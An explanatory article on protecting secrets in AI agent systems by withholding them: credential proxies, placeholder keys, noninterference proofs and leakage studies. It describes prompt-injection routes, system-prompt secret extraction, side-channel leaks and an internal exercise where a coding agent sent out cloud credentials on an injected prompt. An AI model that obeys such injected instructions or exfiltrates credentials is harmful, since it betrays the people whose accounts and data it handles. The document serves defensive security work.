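# Information isolation between AI subprocesses: can a component disclose a value it never received?

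## The claim and the systems it is made about

Information isolation means splitting an AI system into separately run parts and giving each part only the data its job requires. Developers use it to protect secrets such as passwords, access keys, salaries and diagnoses. The reasoning is that a part cannot disclose a value it never received, so nobody needs to trust that part to keep the value secret. How far this holds depends on what counts as receiving and disclosing, and on how the parts connect.

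An online shop might use an AI assistant to handle refunds. To issue one, the assistant must call a payment service, which accepts only requests that include the shop's key, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. According to *Restricted API keys*, a documentation page from the payment company Stripe, anyone who holds a full secret key can create charges, issue refunds, read customer data and trigger payouts. The shop therefore wants the assistant to use the key without its model ever seeing it.

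### One refund, step by step

A customer writes that the shop charged her twice for one order, and attaches a bank statement. Her message goes first to the harness, the ordinary program that calls the model, carries out its requests and decides what it reads. The harness assembles a context window, which is the text the model receives for a single call. Here it contains the shop's instructions, the customer's message and a list of tools, which are functions the harness runs when the model requests them by name. The model can draw only on this text and on what it learned in training.

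The model requests the order record from a lookup tool. It also sends the bank statement to a subagent, a second model call with its own instructions and context window, to get a list of the statement's charges. The harness returns both results to the model. The model then writes a few lines of code that request a refund, and the harness runs them in a sandbox, a confined environment with limited access to files and network. The sandbox has only a placeholder for the key. The request leaves the sandbox through a credential proxy, a program outside the sandbox that replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request. The payment service returns a confirmation, and the model uses it to write a reply.

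| Component | What it receives for this refund | The key? |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The customer's message, the model's requests, all results | No |
| Model | Instructions, tool list, message, results the harness passes on | No |
| Lookup tool | The order number | No |
| Subagent | The bank statement and a question about it | No |
| Sandbox | The model's code and a placeholder | No |
| Credential proxy | The outgoing request, and the key from a store | Yes |
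| Payment service | The completed request | Yes |

Companies already sell this arrangement. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, from June 2026, describes a sandbox that holds only a placeholder. The real key is attached at the network boundary, and only for domains the customer has approved. The design in Docker's *Credentials* is similar, with the real key kept on the host computer. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a variant for shopping agents, which can get a one-time-use card while the cards and bank accounts behind it stay hidden. The agent could still leak the one-time-use card, but it is worth far less than the account.

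### Withholding a value and asking for secrecy

The claim is that a component cannot disclose a value it never receives. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) says that "if credentials never enter the sandbox, they can't be exfiltrated" (carried out without permission). Anthropic adds that this holds whether the cause is a user, an attacker or a model that has found an unexpected route to its goal. The claim covers only disclosure. The refund assistant can still send money to the wrong customer, because it directs the use of a key it cannot see.

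A developer can instead put the secret in the context window and tell the model not to reveal it, which looks similar from outside but is much weaker. OWASP, a security organisation that maintains lists of common software weaknesses, advises against this in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*. The guidance covers the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places at the start of the context window. It says developers should not treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control, and should keep passwords out of it.

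In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) tested whether a catalogue of 363 models could keep a secret placed in their system prompts. They gave each model a random 16-character code and ordered it never to reveal the code, even through poetry, translation or games. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to get each model to reveal its code and succeeded with 296. In more than half of these successes, the agent switched to a language other than English, most often French. A model counted as broken if it revealed the code once, and the catalogue included many cheap and niche models, so the figure does not measure how likely a leading model is to reveal a secret in a single conversation.

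Language models can leak a secret even when they refuse to disclose it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number to protect. The models refused all 160 direct requests for it. The researchers then sent harmless, unrelated requests and trained a small model to guess the secret from the answers. With Claude Opus 4.6, they recovered four-digit secrets in full 82% of the time. They propose that a model told to guard a number suppresses it in other answers too, and that this avoidance leaves a pattern. If that is right, the instruction itself contributes to the leak, and their figures point that way. The small model got about 5% of Opus's digits right under a one-line instruction, no better than guessing, but 64% under a long confidentiality policy. However, the attacker must know the secret's length,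 and two of the eight models never leaked above chance for secrets of four or more digits.

Other researchers have found the same kind of trace using different methods. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) placed a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and asked for lists of random integers. From one list, they could tell which of four PINs the model had, or that it had none, 77% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) used words instead of numbers. A model hiding the word "violin" wrote about a slender stringed instrument of warm amber wood. When the researchers told models to avoid every theme connected with the secret, the writing shifted away from those themes, which was also a clue.

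All these models had received the secret. The refund assistant's model has not, and its context window reads the same whatever the key happens to be, provided that the placeholder and the payment service's replies do not depend on the key. An attacker can analyse its output for as long as he likes and will find no trace, because there is none to find. (Computer scientists call the general property noninterference: what an observer sees stays the same whatever the secret is.)

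Training and instructions, by contrast, only make disclosure less likely. On a benchmark that measures how often attackers can get a model to follow planted instructions, Anthropic reports a success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 of roughly 0.1% on a single attempt and 5–6% after a hundred attempts that adapt to the model's responses. These rates are low for a model, but still too high when the secret is a key that can empty an account.

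### Where the idea comes from

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it would not pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson listed several ways the data could escape. The program could write it to a file in the owner's directory. Less obviously, it could encode data in the bill sent to the owner, or in how heavily it loads the machine, which a second program running at the same time can measure. Lampson called routes like the last one covert channels because they were not built to carry information. He also pointed out that wrong answers give a customer evidence of a fault, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign.

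Total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program, was certain to work, but Lampson thought it "quite impractical". He proposed transitivity instead. If a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, the system must confine that program too. A designer whose model delegates work to subagents faces the same requirement today.

In Lampson's confinement problem, a program holds data and must be prevented from leaking it. Withholding the payment key removes this problem for the model, the subagent and the sandbox, but it remains in full for the credential proxy, which still holds the key. This is still an improvement, because a proxy can be a small conventional program that engineers can read line by line, which nobody can do with a language model.

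*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing secure systems, and the case for isolation rests mostly on two of them. Least privilege requires every program and every user to work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder compared it to the military's "need-to-know" rule, and valued it because it limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to audit when something goes wrong. Complete mediation requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized.

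Under the first rule, the shop does not give the model its key. Without the second rule, withholding the key may achieve nothing, because the model's code could still read it from a file if no check prevents that. Least privilege applies to the key as well as to the model. Stripe, for instance, lets a business create restricted keys, such as one that can only read payment disputes, and recommends them especially for AI agents.

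Saltzer and Schroeder also explained why such systems are hard to prove secure. They wrote that security is a negative requirement because the system must prevent all unauthorized use, and that proving it does so requires showing that the designers anticipated every possible threat.

Language models brought a threat that researchers had no reason to consider in the 1970s papers. A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's message and any documents its tools fetch as one stream of text, and it has to infer which parts to obey. In a prompt injection, an attacker gets text into that stream and the model follows it as if it were a legitimate instruction. Serpa and colleagues call the attack direct when the text arrives in the user's message, and indirect when the attacker plants it in something the model will read later, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output. Anthropic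 gives the example of a coding agent that follows odd instructions in a code repository's README, the file that introduces a project. In the refund example, an attacker could put the instruction in the bank statement as a line of white text.

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model has the tools and reads only trusted input. A quarantined model has no tools and reads the untrusted material, and the designer assumes that an attacker may take control of it at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between the two models.

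Suppose the user wants a summary of her latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and returns only that name. The privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1, which the quarantined model writes and the controller stores as $VAR2. The privileged model then has the controller display $VAR2 to the user, without having read the email or the summary.

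Willison wanted to keep hostile text away from a privileged model, while the shop wants to keep a valuable key away from a model that strangers can influence. Both can use a handle, a name that stands for a stored value, to let a component direct the use of something it never reads. The placeholder in the refund example is a handle. Willison called his solution "pretty bad", chiefly because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. He later welcomed CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind that builds on the pattern and fixes a flaw in it.

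### What changes with agents

Agents, which are models that call tools repeatedly until they finish a task, now depend on these ideas. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) applies the classical principles to agents, and they fit poorly. Least privilege requires knowing in advance what a program is for. An agent learns its task from a sentence, and it needs different permissions to comment on a bug report than to summarize one. Complete mediation requires a sensible place to put the check, but many browser agents act through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks does little to control their effects.

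The system's security now also depends partly on the model, whose behaviour is probabilistic. If a guard correctly refuses 99% of unauthorized requests, an attacker can still look for the other 1%. Designers also cannot simply forbid models to act on instructions they find in what they read, because agents need tool documentation, which consists of such instructions. Because the model is so hard to secure, security depends more on limiting what it can access.

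Agents that write and run code can access a great deal. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, from April 2026, describes an early design for the company's hosted agents in which the model's code ran in the same container as the access tokens. A prompt injection only had to get the model to read its own environment, and an attacker who obtained the tokens could then start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic moved the tokens to where the model's code could not reach them. Restricting the tokens' permissions instead would have meant relying on assumptions about what an increasingly capable model could not do with them.

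A subagent can read a suspicious document and return a few structured facts, so the main model never receives the raw text. But Anthropic warns that delegation gives attackers a new way in if the system trusts a subagent's report more than an ordinary tool result because the report is internal. An injected instruction that survives into the report then carries more authority than it had in the original document.

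In February 2026, Anthropic also ran an internal exercise in which its coding agent, Claude Code, had access to a file of cloud credentials. A researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and got the employee to run it in Claude Code. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt asked the agent to read the file, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Filters that look for departures from the user's wishes could not catch the request because it came from the user, and Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. It concluded that only controls on the agent's environment could have prevented the loss, by blocking the outgoing request whatever its purpose and by keeping the credentials file where the agent could not open it.

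## What "cannot disclose" means exactly

A developer who withholds a key from an agent and then stops worrying about how the agent behaves needs a definition of "cannot disclose" that he can check. The test for noninterference is to run the system twice, changing only the secret, and see whether anything an observer can read differs between the runs.

*Language-Based Security* (Chong and Guo, 2024) traces the comparison to Cohen, who in 1976 called an output strongly dependent on an input if two runs that differ only in that input produce different outputs. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) based a definition of security on a similar idea and introduced the term "noninterference".

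### Noninterference in a deterministic machine

Goguen and Meseguer describe a system as a machine with a state. Users issue commands, each command changes the state, and an output function fixes what each user sees in each state. Suppose that the users in group G handle secrets, and that the users in group G′ must not learn them. Let w be any sequence of commands from all users, and let w∖G be what remains after deleting every command from G. Then G does not interfere with G′ if, for every sequence w and every user u in G′:

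what u sees after w = what u sees after w∖G

Users in G′ therefore see exactly what they would see if nobody in G had used the machine. The condition covers every possible sequence because an attacker needs only one that leaks.

UC Davis' *Lecture 12, April 24* (2026) illustrates this with a machine that stores two bits. One belongs to Heidi, who handles secrets, and the other to Lucy, who may not learn them. The command xor1 flips a bit, and xor0 leaves it unchanged. In the first version, every command acts on both bits. Heidi's bit starts at 0 and Lucy's at 1. Heidi issues xor0, Lucy issues xor1, and Heidi issues xor1. Lucy sees her own bit after each command, so she sees 1, 0, 1. Without Heidi's two commands she would have seen only 0, so Heidi interferes with her. In the second version, each user's commands affect only her own bit, and Lucy sees only the result of her own command. She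 sees 0 whether or not Heidi does anything.

The definition is strict. In another variant, the bits are separate, but the machine displays both of them after every command. Heidi's commands never change Lucy's bit, but each one gives Lucy an extra reading. Noninterference fails because Lucy can count Heidi's commands, even though she cannot tell what they were. An AI system has the same defect if it shows its user a progress mark for every medical record a subagent opens.

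The secret in the refund example is a value rather than a series of commands, so a version of the definition for programs fits it better. Smith's *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* divides a program's data into public and private. The program satisfies noninterference if any two runs that start with the same public data and finish also end with the same public data, regardless of the private data they started with.

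The refund assistant's context window passes this test only if the shop's original key and its replacement both work and carry the same permissions. If the new key has expired, the payment service returns an error, which enters the context window. The exact claim is therefore that the context window contains no information about which working key the shop has. A developer has to say which values of the secret the comparison covers and which observer it concerns, since the payment service reads the key in every request. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues found that a range of formally verified systems use different versions of noninterference, often with small variations that complicate what each one guarantees.

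### A model that samples its output

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs can give different answers even if the secret had no influence. Comparing single runs therefore cannot reliably show whether the secret affected the output.

Comparing the sets of possible outputs instead would miss serious leaks. Smith gives an example from McLean in which the secret is a number from 1 to 100. Two concurrent programs write to the same public variable. One writes the secret, and the other writes a random number from 1 to 100. A coin flip decides which one runs last and so sets the final value. Any number from 1 to 100 can come out, whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs never changes. But the secret comes out with probability 101/200, because the copy runs last half the time and the random number matches the secret in another 1/200 of cases. Every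 other number has probability 1/200. An observer who assumes the final value is the secret is therefore right slightly more than half the time.

For a model that samples, then, the probabilities have to match. Noninterference requires that for every output o and any two secrets s and s′:

P(o | s) = P(o | s′)

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a programming language for agents and proves that every program in it satisfies a slightly weaker form of this condition. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, this weaker condition reduces to the usual one for deterministic programs.

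It is weaker because it allows the secret to affect whether the agent finishes, as almost all guarantees of this kind do. Smith gives the example of a program that loops forever unless the secret is zero, so anyone who can see whether it stopped learns something about the secret. Garby and colleagues prove a limit on this leak. The statistical distance between the outputs for two secrets (half the sum of all differences in probability) is at most the average of the two chances of not finishing. If an agent fails to finish 2% of the time with one secret and 4% with another, the distance is at most 3%.

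Testing the condition takes many runs. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) uses the same requirement to check that a security test's verdict does not depend on irrelevant details such as a random seed. On a server where even identical runs can differ, a tester can only compare how often each outcome occurs. A difference in frequency counts as evidence only if it exceeds the difference between repeated runs with nothing changed.

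*PACE* (2026), a defence for agents that use tools, calls probabilistic noninterference "the yardstick we measure against, not a property we claim". *AgentSecBench* (2026) tests agents against a relaxed version of noninterference, in which the tester specifies which leaks are acceptable. It treats an agent as a random process that turns instructions and outside text into an output.

### Explicit and implicit flows

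An agent that manages a bank account can leak the balance in two ways. In an explicit flow, the program copies the secret, or data computed from it, to a place an observer can read:

```
balance = read_balance()
text = "Balance: " + str(balance)
send_email(outsider, text)
```

In an implicit flow, the secret shows through what the program does:

```
balance = read_balance()
if balance > 10000:
    send_email(outsider, "Hello")
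```

This email contains no digit of the balance, but the outsider who receives it learns that the balance is above 10,000. If he knows the program and no email comes, he learns that the balance is 10,000 or less. A filter that searches outgoing messages for the balance would stop the explicit flow but miss the implicit one. A monitor that watches a single run can miss it too, because when no email goes out there is no action to inspect. Garby and colleagues use almost the same example to show how an injected instruction could leak a balance. An agent's choice of tools, or the order in which it calls them, can reveal a secret the same way.

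Stopping implicit flows in a component that holds the secret limits what the component can do. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that labels data as an agent handles it. FIDES guarantees only the absence of explicit flows, a property called explicit secrecy. The paper argues that full noninterference would be too restrictive, because an agent that had called a tool able to read secret data could then call almost no tool whose effects an outsider can see.

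A component that never received the balance cannot copy it into an email or make a decision that depends on it. Withholding the value blocks both kinds of flow while leaving the component free to send emails and call its tools in any order.

### Why the component's abilities do not matter

Nobody can list everything a language model might do with its input, so the core claim needs a proof that covers every possible behaviour. The data-processing inequality from information theory provides one.

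Let S be the secret, X everything the component receives, and O everything it outputs. The proof measures leakage in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The mutual information I(S;X) is the average number of bits that X reveals about S. In the words of a lecture from Aarhus University (2025), it is the "initial uncertainty" minus the "remaining uncertainty":

I(S;X) = H(S) − H(S|X)

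Here H(S) is the uncertainty about the secret before anyone sees X, and H(S|X) is the average uncertainty afterwards. Mutual information is never negative, and lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that it is zero exactly when S and X are independent. In that case, seeing X does not change anyone's estimate of S.

The proof assumes that the component works only from X. It may also use randomness of its own, as long as this has nothing to do with the secret. Once X is fixed, then, the secret has no further influence on O, and I(S;O|X) = 0. Xie, in *Lecture 4*, proves the inequality by splitting the information that X and O jointly carry about S in two different ways:

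I(S; X,O) = I(S;X) + I(S;O|X)

I(S; X,O) = I(S;O) + I(S;X|O)

In the upper line, I(S;O|X) is zero by assumption, so the total equals I(S;X). In the lower line, I(S;X|O) cannot be negative, so the total is at least I(S;O). It follows that:

I(S;O) ≤ I(S;X)

Processing the input cannot add information about the secret. If the input X is independent of the secret S, the mutual information between them is zero. The mutual information between the output and S must then also be zero, so the output is independent of S.

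Writing out the probabilities shows why the component's abilities and intentions do not matter. The chance of an output o when the secret is s is a sum over all possible inputs x:

P(o | s) = Σ P(o | x) · P(x | s)

The component's behaviour appears only in P(o | x), the chance that it answers x with o. A model that is more capable, controlled by an attacker, or disposed to leak has a different P(o | x). But if X is independent of S, P(x | s) is the same for every secret, so the sum is too, whatever the component does. This is the noninterference condition for a model that samples.

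*PACE* shows how useful this is. Its defender cannot retrain the model or list every context in which it might run, and so cannot establish how the model will behave. The proof instead requires knowledge of the inputs, which a developer can control.

X must be everything the component receives, taken together, because pieces that are harmless separately may reveal the secret in combination. Xie's lecture gives an example with two fair coins. Suppose the result of one coin is the secret and the component receives only the result of the other, which reveals nothing about the secret. If the component also receives the total number of heads, it can always work out the secret. The total alone would reveal the secret only half the time, when it is zero or two.

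Now suppose the component receives the visible coin in one message and, in another, only whether the two coins match. Neither message alone gives any information about the secret coin, but together they determine it. A developer who checks each message separately would approve both. The same problem arises when the messages arrive on different days, if the component remembers the first one.

### Counting what a hint gives away

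Even if X is not independent of S, the inequality means that the component can reveal no more about S than it received. For example, a company has eight salary bands, and an employee is equally likely to be in any of them. A subagent that writes her a reference letter must not learn her band.

The uncertainty is three bits, because three yes/no answers can distinguish eight values. Without a hint, an attacker's best guess is right 1 time in 8. This chance of naming the secret exactly in one try is called Bayes vulnerability (Alvim, 2018), and it equals the probability of the most likely value.

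Now suppose the harness reveals only that the band is above 4. Four values remain, so the best guess succeeds 1 time in 4, and the subagent has learned one bit. No other yes/no hint computed from the band can raise the overall chance above 1 in 4, because a guesser picks one band for "yes" and one for "no" and can therefore be right for at most two of the eight bands.

Each further hint can at most double the chance. Three hints that each halve the remaining bands raise it from 1 in 8 to 1 in 4, then 1 in 2, then certainty. Badly chosen hints raise it less. If the subagent learns whether the band is 1, whether it is 2 and whether it is 3, its best guess is right only half the time.

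Two hints can also raise the chance of a correct guess equally but reveal different numbers of bits. "Is it band 1?" and "is it above 4?" both raise the chance to 1 in 4, but the first reveals only 0.54 bits on average, while the second reveals one. For most employees, the answer to "is it band 1?" is "no", which rules out only one of the eight bands, but for those in band 1 it reveals their exact band. A developer who reports only the average number of bits can hide this harm.

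Some systems use these limits deliberately. In FIDES, the planning model can query a quarantined model that reads restricted data, and the system can restrict the answer to yes or no. Costa and colleagues count such an answer as carrying at most one bit, so a policy may allow it where free text would be too risky.

The limit applies to each answer, so repeated answers can reveal more than the limit allows. Garby and colleagues found this weakness in CaMeL, the design from Google DeepMind. CaMeL checks each attempted action against its security policy, and whether it blocks an attempt can depend on a secret. When it does, the result reveals one bit. CaMeL runs inside an ordinary loop that retries after a failure, and its tracking does not cover the loop. A program that adapts each attempt to the last result can therefore extract the whole secret one bit at a time. A four-digit PIN takes 14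 attempts and a 128-bit key takes 128.

### A lucky guess is not a leak

A subagent given no hint can still write "band 5" in its letter and be right by chance. It has not disclosed anything in the exact sense, because it would have written "band 5" just as often if the employee had been in band 2. A reader who knows this learns nothing about the band from the letter and should still give band 5 a 1 in 8 chance. He may believe the letter anyway, which could embarrass the employee as much as a real leak.

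To tell the two apart, a tester can repeat the experiment with different secrets. If he draws a new band at random for each of 800 runs and the subagent names a band every time, guessing should produce about 100 correct answers and only rarely more than 130. If 200 answers are correct, the subagent is receiving information from somewhere.

The tester has to check whether anything in the output varies with the secret, including word choice, length and which tools the subagent called, because counting correct answers can miss a leak. For example, a subagent that always names the next band up (and band 1 for band 8) is never right, but anyone who knows the rule can work out the exact band from its answer.

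The harder a secret is to guess, the more strongly one correct answer suggests that the component received it. If the secret is one of eight bands, a correct answer is very little evidence. If it is a random code of sixteen letters and digits, a guess succeeds less than once in 10²⁴ tries, so a component that outputs the code has almost certainly received it.

The baseline also depends on what people already know. Lecture slides from Boston University describe a secret with ten possible values, one of which has probability one half. Anyone who guesses that value is right half the time without any leak. Many passwords that people choose themselves are similarly predictable, and isolation does not protect a password that an attacker would try first.

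If the payroll system reports whether each guess is right, the subagent can identify the band in at most seven tries. It never receives the value directly, but each reply is a new input that depends on the value, so the proof no longer guarantees zero leakage.

### Five premises

The inequality is a theorem, so it cannot fail. But a real system may not meet its assumptions, and a secret may also escape through some other component whose output the theorem does not cover. A developer who relies on isolation is therefore relying on five premises:

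| Premise | How it could fail for the refund assistant | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every input is on the diagram | An error message carries the key back to the model | The component's own output |
| 2. Permitted inputs say nothing about the secret | The order history lets the model work out a customer's diagnosis | The component's own output |
| 3. The component's weights and stored state say nothing about the secret | The key once appeared in public code, and the model trained on it | The component's own output |
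| 4. No other component releases the secret at this one's request | The model requests a page on an attacker's site, and the proxy adds the key | The system as a whole |
| 5. The running machine behaves as the diagram says | The time a reply takes depends on the secret | Both |

The premises about inputs, weights and stored state are what the proof needs. Let W stand for the weights and stored state. The component's output depends on W as well as on X, so the full inequality is:

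I(S;O) ≤ I(S; X,W)

If the diagram leaves out an input, then X is incomplete and the inequality does not apply to the real component. If the diagram is complete, the output reveals nothing about the secret as long as X and W together are independent of it. As with the coins, it is not enough for each to be independent of the secret on its own.

Inputs are easy to overlook because they need not be messages. The example in the UC Davis lecture has three components, Louie, Dewey and Hughie. Hughie reads a secret bit but has no public output. Louie and Dewey write to a public channel but never read the secret, so each of the three components satisfies noninterference on its own.

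Louie and Dewey also each send messages to Hughie through a buffer that holds one message. Each fills his buffer, tries to send a second message, and has to wait until Hughie takes the first. After the wait, Louie always writes 0 to the public channel and Dewey always writes 1. Hughie takes Louie's message if the secret bit is 0 and Dewey's if it is 1, and the other keeps waiting. The public channel then shows the secret, although neither Louie nor Dewey ever read it. Their diagrams omit the permission to continue, which is also an input. A subagent that waits for a free place in a queue receives the same kind of input.

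Goguen and Meseguer acknowledged that their model does not cover users who work out forbidden information from information they are allowed to have, which is a danger when permitted inputs contain clues about the secret. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a lecture on their paper, adds that the model implicitly assumes a machine with no sensitive information in its initial state. The definition compares runs with and without the secret users' commands, so a machine that started with a secret in memory could show it to everyone and still pass. A developer can often inspect an ordinary program's initial state, but a language model starts with weights shaped by an enormous amount of text, and nobody can read through them to check for a particular value.

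The premise about other components covers leaks that do not appear in the model's own output. Suppose an injected instruction gets the refund assistant's model to request a page on the attacker's site, and a proxy attaches the key to every outgoing request. The model's request is the same whatever the key is, so the model satisfies noninterference, but the proxy still sends the key to the attacker. To prevent this, a developer has to apply the definition to everything that leaves the system, and the proxy must itself restrict which destinations can receive the key.

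Everything above also depends on the running machine matching the diagram. Goguen and Meseguer wrote that, besides verifying the design, someone must verify that the code follows it, down to how the machine handles interrupts and memory. The UC Davis lecture makes the same point about a standard method for proving noninterference: a proof about the design doesn't cover how people implement and operate the system.

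Even correct code has physical effects that a diagram omits. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, point out that a system protects secrets only relative to a model of what attackers can observe. A program may be secure on an abstract computer that uses no electricity but leak secrets on a smart card that draws its power from an untrusted terminal. Costa and colleagues exclude timing and network packet length from their model, so their guarantee does not cover an attacker who measures either.

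## Not being given a value and being unable to get it

The data-processing inequality protects a secret only if the component's complete input contains no information about it. A developer can check this for a model that answers a single prompt and has no tools, because the harness writes the whole context window. An agent with tools chooses part of its input. It can open a file, run a program or call a web service, and the harness adds the result to its next context window, so checking the text it starts with is not enough.

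### Three meanings of "the agent doesn't have the key"

A developer who says that the refund assistant doesn't have the payment key could mean three different things:

- The key is absent from the context window, so the model has not read it.
- The key is absent from the environment where the agent's code runs, so no file, variable or memory that the code can read contains it.
- The key is unobtainable, so no request the agent can make, to any program or service, brings back the key or information about it.

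If the key is in a file in the sandbox, the model can get it even though the context window does not contain it. The model can write one line of code that prints the file, and the harness returns the output.

A sandbox that holds no credentials may still be able to get them if it runs on a rented cloud machine. Cloud providers run a metadata service, an internal web address from which a machine can fetch temporary credentials for the account it belongs to. A search of the sandbox's files and variables would find nothing, but code in the sandbox could fetch working credentials with a single request if the network allows it.

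For an agent with tools, only unobtainability supports the claim that it cannot disclose the key. The proof for a single input extends to this case. Let rₜ be the agent's request at step t, xₜ the reply, and hₜ everything exchanged before that step. If the agent starts out with no information about the secret s, the probability of a whole exchange is a product over all its steps:

P(exchange | s) = Π P(rₜ | hₜ) · P(xₜ | hₜ, rₜ, s)

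The first factor describes how the agent picks its next request, and the second describes how the surroundings reply. The agent's behaviour appears only in the first. If the probabilities of the replies to each possible request don't depend on the secret s, then s drops out of the product and no strategy can extract any information about it. If the reply to at least one possible request depends on s, that guarantee no longer holds, even if no agent has ever made that request.

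### Keys within reach

Developers often give a program its key through an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to the program at startup. Cloudflare calls this arguably the simplest way to authenticate an agent but also the least secure, because the developer must trust the sandbox not to leak the key. On Linux, a process can read all its own environment variables from a single file.

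In July 2026, Red Hat tested whether an attacker could get that file. It ran the same coding agent in three set-ups, with an attacker's server listening nearby. The first was a small virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. The second was Nvidia's OpenShell sandbox, whose proxy allowed traffic only to the server running the model. The third combined both protections. Red Hat assumed that a prompt injection had already succeeded and ran the attacker's command directly.

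In the set-up with only a virtual machine, the command read every environment variable of its process and sent them to the attacker. OpenShell's proxy blocked the same request in the other two set-ups. A virtual machine makes it harder for code to break out and tamper with neighbouring systems, but here the data was already inside the virtual machine with the agent, and the command could send it out over ordinary network traffic.

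The proxy stopped the agent from sending the key but not from reading it. An agent that has read a key might still include it in a reply to its user or in a request to a permitted host, so the developer has to secure every channel the agent can send data through.

In an exercise Anthropic ran in February 2026, Claude Code sent out credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The credentials were not in its context window when the session began, but it could also reach them, because they were in a file in the employee's home directory and Claude Code runs on the user's own machine with access to the user's files. All 25 runs repeated one prompt that had already worked, so the figure measures how reliably that attack repeats and is weak evidence of how often attacks succeed in general.

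Asking the user for permission is a weak barrier in such cases, since Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of the requests Claude Code showed them. Claude Code also comes with a sandbox that blocks network access by default. The sandbox allows reads, so it too mainly prevents a component from sending a value out.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, instead keeps credentials out of its code's reach, in the host computer's keychain, the operating system's password store. The code runs in a virtual machine that can access the folder the user has selected and Claude's own settings folder. Anthropic warns that the code could still reach files the user never shared if an approved folder contains a symbolic link, a file that points to another location, and the system checks the path before following the link.

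### A request through a credential proxy

A credential proxy lets an agent use a key even though its sandbox contains only a placeholder. OpenAI documents this for its hosted agents, using the example of a request to GitHub, a site where developers store code. The key is a GitHub token, a string that gives access to an account.

1. The developer stores the token in a vault outside the sandbox, along with a variable name and a list of hosts that may receive it. The sandbox starts with a placeholder in that variable, and code that prints the variable gets the placeholder.
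2. The agent's code writes a request for the user's account details. It puts the placeholder in a header, one of the labelled lines that precede the body of a web request, and sends the request to GitHub.
3. The proxy intercepts the request and checks its destination against two lists. One controls which hosts the sandbox can connect to at all, and the other controls which hosts can receive this token.
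4. GitHub is on both lists, so the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.
5. GitHub accepts the token and returns the account details, which go back to the sandbox.

A host can be on the first list but not the second. In Anthropic's version of the scheme, according to *Authenticate with vaults*, a request to such a host goes out with the literal placeholder in it, which is useless to whoever receives it.

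The proxy has to read and change a request that the sandbox has encrypted for its destination. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* (2026), an outside inspection of Anthropic's hosted agents, found that Anthropic's proxy decrypts all outgoing traffic and re-encrypts it. The proxy's operator can therefore see everything the agent sends.

Confining the agent also requires blocking every other route out. From inside the sandbox, Pluto Security removed the proxy settings and tried to connect directly. The sandbox could not look up any host's address, and a firewall dropped connections to known addresses. The cloud metadata service was also unreachable.

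Placeholders work only for keys that a program sends unchanged. Some services, including Amazon's cloud, require the program to compute a signature from the key, and a signature computed from a placeholder is invalid. OpenAI advises developers to keep such a key in their own application and give the agent a tool that performs the operation.

Docker does something similar for SSH keys, which programmers use to log in to servers and sign their work. Code in the sandbox can request signatures from a program on the host but cannot read the private key. This does not strictly satisfy noninterference, because a signature depends on the key used to make it. The key's secrecy depends on how hard it is to compute a private key from its signatures.

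### Anthropic's Managed Agents and Docker's sandboxes

Managed Agents normally run in Anthropic's cloud, while the Docker sandboxes compared here run on the user's own computer. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes how these sandboxes handle keys. Docker has one category for keys to services that it or an add-on has already set up, and another, called custom secrets, that users configure for anything else.

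| | Managed Agents | Docker's local sandboxes |
|---|---|---|
| Where the key is stored | Anthropic's vault | The computer's keychain, or a protected file on Linux machines without one |
| What the sandbox holds | A placeholder | A placeholder |
| Which hosts can receive the key | Those on a list, or any host the sandbox can reach | Those set for the service, or those the user names for a custom secret |
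| Where the proxy inserts the key | Headers and body, unless the developer chooses one | Headers only |
| Secrets in the response | A returned token arrives unredacted | The proxy masks custom secrets that it recognizes |

The choice of which hosts can receive the key matters most. Anthropic strongly recommends listing them, but a developer can choose "unrestricted", for instance if they can't predict which sites the agent will need. The sandbox's network rules are then the only limit on where the key can go, according to Anthropic's API reference. Pluto Security found in April 2026 that those rules were unrestricted by default. With both settings unrestricted, the proxy would add the key even to a request to an attacker's server.

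In August 2026, Docker's *Manage credentials* still described a proxy that replaced a custom secret's placeholder wherever it appeared in a request, and it didn't mention masking. By December, the proxy inserted keys only into particular headers and only over encrypted connections. Schmid's *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* similarly gives GitHub's command-line program a dummy token and has the network layer of Google's hosted agents supply the real one.

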